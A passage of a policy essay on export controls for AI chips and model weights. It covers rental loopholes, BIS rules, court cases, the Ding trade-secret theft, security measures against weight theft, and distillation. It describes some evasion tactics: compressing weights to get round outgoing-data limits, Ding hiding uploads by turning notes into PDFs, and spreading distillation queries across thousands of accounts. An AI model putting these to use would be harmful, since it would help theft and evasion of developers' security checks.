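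Closing off large rentals could make smuggling more attractive. Suppose a Chinese company needs 5,000 chips and can lawfully rent them in Johor for less than it would cost to buy and run smuggled ones, so it has little reason to deal with a smuggler. Once the rental needs a licence that BIS may refuse, the company might pay twice the manufacturer's price for chips it can keep at home. The rule's restrictions on remote access may therefore increase the incentive for diversion, even though its restrictions on the five countries make diversion harder.

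There is still a case for the restriction, because a company can train the same model on a rented cluster as on one it owns, so controls on shipments alone would leave a large gap. However, a data centre in Malaysia can quickly cut off a tenant, while the US government cannot recall a server from Shenzhen. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, researchers at CNAS, have similarly argued that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them. If the price of smuggled Blackwell chips jumps in the months after the rule takes effect, that will be a sign that some of the tenants it turned away are trying to buy hardware instead.

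## Can the same enforcement protect model weights?

Model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, can run wherever somebody has a copy and enough chips, whereas a smuggled chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Training the most advanced models ties up thousands of chips for months, but a one-terabyte file of weights could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

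If enforcement agents stop nine chip shipments out of ten, the buyer gets only a tenth of the chips, but a thief has to steal a model's weights only once to get the whole model. Even if a developer's security defeats nine out of ten attempts, a thief who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding. The theft may go unnoticed because the file doesn't pass through customs and the developer still has the original. If agents do find a stolen copy, they can't know that it is the only one. Hsu and Cadence's sales staff also wanted their goods to reach China, whereas a developer whose weights turn up there is probably the victim of a theft.

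### What the law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put model weights on the Commerce Control List in January 2025. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about what 100,000 H100 chips perform in 30 days at 40% of peak speed. Exporting such weights anywhere required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. But companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could hold the weights in most countries without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

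In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. A year later GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that should have gone to Congress, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The remote-access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Neither law firm describes a new control on weights to replace them.

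Closed American weights are still subject to the EAR. Without their own entry on the control list, they would probably count as EAR99, like Coastal's brushes. A developer would then need a licence to send them to most companies on the Entity List, to an embargoed country such as Iran, or to a buyer it knew would use them in a missile programme. It could probably send them to an unlisted commercial company in China without a licence, unless BIS had told it that it needed one.

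Chip licences can also restrict weights. Since January 2026, cloud companies that receive H200-class chips under BIS's policy for China have had to promise not to transfer weights trained on them, National Law Review reports.

The EAR treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that direct access to weights is probably a release. But as long as weights have no entry on the control list, a developer can generally let foreign employees work with them without a licence. The 2025 control would have required licences for some staff but exempted some regular foreign employees, according to Perkins Coie.

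BIS can still impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department did this to Anthropic, an American AI developer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter two weeks later exempted its foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable returned on July 1 with added safeguards.

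The letter's legal basis was weaker because it covered use of the models as well as possession of their weights. BIS had previously said that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

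Openly published weights are largely outside these rules. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software and technology are not subject to the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on sharing them further. A developer can therefore post weights online for anyone to download, including a company on the Entity List. The section leaves open whether the owner must have agreed to publication, so if a thief posted a closed model's weights online, lawyers could argue that those weights were also no longer subject to the EAR.

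### Roth and the encryption dispute

Prosecutors have won cases over exports of information, including one against John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on an Air Force project to control drones in flight using plasma, an electrically charged gas. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project. In 2006 he also took project documents to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

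A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of military items.

Roth's case shows that the government can prove an illegal export without a parcel or a customs form. Investigators had emails, witnesses and evidence that Roth had ignored a warning. But he chose to share the data, and the arms export rules clearly covered it. Prosecutors would find it harder to pursue a developer whose Chinese employee worked on weights that aren't on any control list, and the case offers little help against a hacker who steals weights.

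The government had less success with encryption. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The rules restricted source code (the instructions a programmer writes) on a disk but not in a printed book, so PGP's supporters later exported the code as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. Nobody could export a large model this way, because a trillion weights, printed at 5,000 a page, would fill 200 million pages.

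Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour by two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor. It did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

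These rulings would help someone who wanted to publish weights more than someone who wanted to keep them secret, and they would not help a thief at all. Even a publisher might lose, because programmers write source code for other people to read, while weights come out of an automatic process and mean little to a human reader. The Bernstein panel also said that it was not treating all software as expression. A publisher could reply that researchers learn from weights by studying and modifying them, but no court has settled the question.

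BIS generally exempts published material from the EAR, but it still controls some published encryption software and published files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could try to add the weights of dangerous models to these exceptions, though the publishers would probably sue on free-speech grounds.

### The theft at Google

Trade-secret law already treats the owner of stolen files as a victim. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described the chips and software that Google used to train AI models, rather than the models' weights. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train its own large models.

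On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The espionage counts required proof that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Business Today (2026) reports that the judge later set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish either, but left the theft convictions in place.

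In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding's sentence was almost the same as one a California court had imposed that June for conspiring to export AI chips, so an insider who expects millions from a Chinese investor has little reason to fear one of these laws more than the other.

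Google's records contained evidence of the theft for months before anyone acted on it. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google searched his past network activity only in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The search found uploads going back to May 2022.

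### Which tools still work?

BIS's existing tools are more useful against a developer that chooses to export weights than against a thief.

| Tool | Willing exporter | Theft | Replacement or addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | Useful | Useful if somebody knows | Rewards that don't depend on a fine |
| Shipping data | Fails for transfers over a network | Fails | Access logs and limits on outgoing data |
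| End-use checks | Weak | Fails | Security inspections before a transfer |
| Self-disclosure | Useful for mistakes | Weak | Mandatory theft reports |
| Fines | Useful | Weak, and may discourage reports | Penalties for poor security and concealment |
| Denial orders | Strong | Fails against the thief | Cutting the recipient off from chips and cloud services |

Tips should work about as well for weights as for goods, because a colleague may notice an unexplained download or a second job. But the whistleblower bill before Congress would offer little reward, because informants would receive a share of the fine, and a foreign laboratory that holds a stolen model may never pay one. The government could offer a fixed reward for information that stops a theft or identifies the recipient.

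Shipping data is useless when the exporter sends a file over a network, because there is no carrier or customs declaration. The nearest equivalent is the developer's access logs, which should record who opened the weights, from which machine, and how much data was transferred out. Someone also has to read the logs, as the Ding case shows.

A developer can gain time to notice a theft by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits. With a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, for example, a one-terabyte model would take 20 days to copy. A thief could cut that to five days by compressing the file to a quarter of its size.

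Insider-threat programmes also limit who can reach the weights. If each employee with access has a one in a thousand chance of trying to steal them in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is 39% with 500 such employees and 2% with 20. Requiring two people to approve each transfer makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Excluding people by nationality is much cruder and could lock out staff who are trying to make the model safe. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

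An end-use check can show that a foreign data centre has the weights it declared, but it can't rule out that someone has made another copy. Inspectors would do more good before the transfer, by checking whether the data centre could resist a theft. Cloud companies could also question customers early. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, since withdrawn, they were to treat some requests for help in training a powerful model as a red flag and ask whether the customer meant to export the weights.

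Fines can give a developer a reason to check a customer before it sends weights abroad. They are harder to apply to a theft, partly because a stolen file has no sale price. BIS might be limited to the fixed sum per violation, which is far less than the cost of training a leading model. It could try to count each copy as a separate violation, as it did with Lambda's software updates. But a developer that has been hacked has not obviously exported anything, and without a duty to secure its weights it may have broken no export rule.

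A denial order could ruin a developer that deliberately sold weights to a forbidden buyer. It would make little sense to use one against a developer whose weights were stolen, and a thief working for a foreign intelligence service would ignore it. The recipient is a better target because it needs chips to run the stolen weights, and BIS can put it on the Entity List. The EAR also forbids anyone to store, use or sell an item knowing that it was exported illegally, so an American cloud company that knowingly hosted the stolen weights could face a penalty.

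### Why a developer might keep quiet

A developer whose model weights are stolen may have no violation to disclose but still have a lot to lose by reporting the theft. Customers may leave, shareholders may sue, and investigators may discover that the company ignored its own security rules or gave access to someone who needed a licence. After officials received a report that researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, the June 2026 letter cut off Anthropic's access to its newest products for weeks. A developer could reasonably fear a similar response to news of a theft.

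Suppose a theft would cost a developer $50 million in lost business once it became public, and the theft has a 20% chance of becoming public if the developer doesn't report it. Reporting costs $50 million, while silence costs $10 million on average. Suppose the government also fines any developer that loses its weights $100 million, whether or not it reports the theft. Reporting then costs $150 million and silence $30 million on average, so the fine raises the advantage of silence from $40 million to $120 million.

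Penalizing only concealment has the opposite effect. In the same example, reporting a theft costs less on average than hiding it once the penalty for hiding it exceeds $200 million. BIS's fixed sum is far below that, so Congress would have to set a different maximum.

Defence contractors must already report a cyber incident affecting certain military information to the Defense Department within 72 hours, and the department may not treat the report by itself as evidence of inadequate security. A similar rule for weights could require a confidential report within three days of finding good evidence of a theft. The government could then warn other developers, watch for the model abroad and act against the recipient. It should still be able to penalise a developer that had ignored known weaknesses; otherwise firms could use a prompt report to excuse years of neglect.

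A duty to report what a company discovers can discourage it from looking, so the rule would also have to require access logs and outside audits. Auditors could stage a theft using a harmless file the same size as the model weights, and see whether anyone noticed and how long it took.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as the Chinese company DeepSeek of extracting its models' capabilities this way.

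Theft gives the thief an exact copy of the model, including abilities the developer has hidden from the public. Distillation uses the model's answers to train a different model, usually an imperfect imitation, and the rival has to pay for the training. A control on weights would not stop distillation, because the original file never moves. Security measures on the file would not detect it either, because the rival receives the answers through the same channel as every other customer.

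Harvard Law Review doubts that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to a release of its technology, though Commerce could argue that it does. The EAR excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a model's answers a controlled release.

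Developers have to rely mainly on identity checks, limits on use, and contracts that forbid customers from training rival models. A careful rival could spread ten million questions across 20,000 accounts, or 500 each, which an ordinary customer might ask in a few weeks. The developer is more likely to notice if it looks for accounts that share payment details or ask similar questions.

### Should governments control weights at all?

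BIS made the main argument for controlling weights in 2025. A rival can often find out how a model is designed, but without the weights it has to repeat the training, which takes thousands of chips. Without export controls on weights, a country that cannot buy those chips can acquire the trained model instead. Whoever holds the weights can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon. After a single leak, the government may never regain control of the weights.

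Opponents reply that the capabilities spread anyway. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and an early version of Mythos did so in three, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. American government evaluators judged in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, was comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, because AI is hard to contain and easy to adapt.

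If the gap is about six months, a control on weights protects a six-month lead. That could still be valuable if software companies used the time to repair the flaws a new model can find, but much less so if they waited for the attacks to begin. Regulators would also need to revise the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

Critics also point to the loss of trust after the June 2026 letter. Lawfare reports that a Japanese developer advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls, and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open weights to customers who wanted independence. The loss of trust is a strong objection to cutting off access without warning, but a weaker one to controlling weights, because the 2025 rule left customers free to use closed models over the internet and very few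 of them would have received the weights anyway.

A harder objection is that thieves do not apply for licences and developers already have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but those reasons may be too weak. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a $50 million security measure would cut the chance of a theft by two percentage points. On average, the measure would save society $220 million, including $20 million for the developer. A developer considering only its own losses would not buy it, even though the benefit to society exceeds the price.

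This is a better argument for compulsory security than for an export licence. BIS could make security a condition of sending weights to a data centre in Malaysia, as the 2025 rule did. But leading American developers typically keep their models on servers in the United States and let foreign customers use them remotely, as Tech Policy Press points out. A condition attached to exports would not cover those servers, which are an obvious target for thieves.
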